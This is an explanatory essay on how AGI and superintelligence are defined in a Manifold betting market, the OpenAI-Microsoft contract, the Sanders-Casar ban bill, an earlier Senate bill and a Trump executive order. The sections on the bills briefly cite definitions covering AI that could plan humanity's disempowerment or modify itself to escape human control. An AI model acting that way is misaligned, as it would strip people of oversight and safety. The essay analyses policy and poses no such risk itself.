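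When a question is vaguer, the person who helps settle it may have a stake in the answer. RemNi set up *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of several betting markets about AGI on the site Manifold. After RemNi's account was deleted, a moderator had to help choose between two definitions for settling the bets. One was an extreme version of the Turing test, and the other was a "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. The moderator expected the second to be harder to satisfy, and disclosed having bet heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years.

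### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so a lot of money depended on how their contract defined AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the clause changed.

| Date | How anyone would know that AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
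| 2018 | OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
| April 2026 | The new terms no longer appear to depend on AGI |

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most pay, or whether the people doing the work have AI to help them.

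The profit test, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024, avoids these questions because it does not compare machines with humans. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, since a company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, while a machine better than every human might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test also relied on a forecast of whether OpenAI's systems were able to make the profits, rather than on profits already made, which accountants could agree on.

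The panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, but it still needed criteria. Its ruling could have set a definite date for AGI even though the term is vague, as a court's ruling can. By then, less depended on the ruling. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement said that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models made after AGI. Microsoft could still lose its exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

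In April 2026 the companies replaced these terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which fits Brockman's later remark that AGI is no longer a trigger. OpenAI (2026) said the amended agreement brought "greater predictability", and informed people can agree on whether a date has passed even if they disagree about whether AGI has been reached.

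So when OpenAI welcomed everyone to "the AGI era" five months later, no panel had to decide whether it was right.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so its definition of superintelligence would matter.

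*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

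*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill's standard as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Under that wording, a machine that only matched humans would be legal, although the summary's wording would ban it.

A court would have to decide which humans the law meant. The best models of 2026 already do better than an average adult without AI on many kinds of test, so if the law meant that adult, a prosecutor could argue that these tests cover a broad range. If it meant teams of experts with the latest tools, a defence lawyer could point to many tasks on which people still improve the results.

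The second part of the definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a system could do to people. But nobody could safely run the decisive test, so experts would have to infer the answer from weaker evidence.

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six traits the bill lists is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

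The article argues that the law would ban AI already in use. People could dispute whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, since the law, unlike Anthropic's safety policy, gives no number. But a system that automates research would break the law however little it sped up the work. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

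That statement suggests the sponsors may want the ban to cover existing systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives their aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders told Cappelletti that a system smarter than people could act independently of them. If he is right, legislators would need to stop companies before such a system exists, because a ban that took effect only afterwards might come too late. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill for similar reasons.

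This is a good argument for setting the threshold before superintelligence, but it doesn't justify any particular list of traits. "Automate" could mean doing all of AI research or just some of the coding. A law would ban none of today's models under the first reading but most of the leading ones under the second. Legislators could specify which they mean by stating what share of the work a system may do.

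In November 2026 Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law wouldn't need to compare AI with humans, just as an intelligence explosion might not need machines to surpass humans at everything. The law would still have to specify how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, because current systems already write code that goes into their successors. According to Reason, the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

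An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, had a stricter definition but milder consequences. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most areas, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. It would set up a government program to test for such dangers. Testing a system that turned out to be harmless would waste some time and money, a much smaller mistake than imprisoning somebody for building it.

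### An order that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

A week after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump gave the word almost the opposite meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order for federal agencies that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use.

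*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to pursue objectives set by people, and it doesn't mention human ability. A spam filter that learns to predict which emails are junk would qualify, although nobody would say it had surpassed its users.

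Two informed people could therefore agree about most systems without asking what tools the humans had. But in this sense the world has had "Super Intelligence" for decades, so its arrival can't be the event Bostrom or Sanders had in mind.

The legal meaning could change. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) gives the deadline as November 28 and says the old definition applies until Congress changes it. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* also says the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

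Other officials have refused to adopt the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to the "high bar of super intelligence", but he didn't define that bar.
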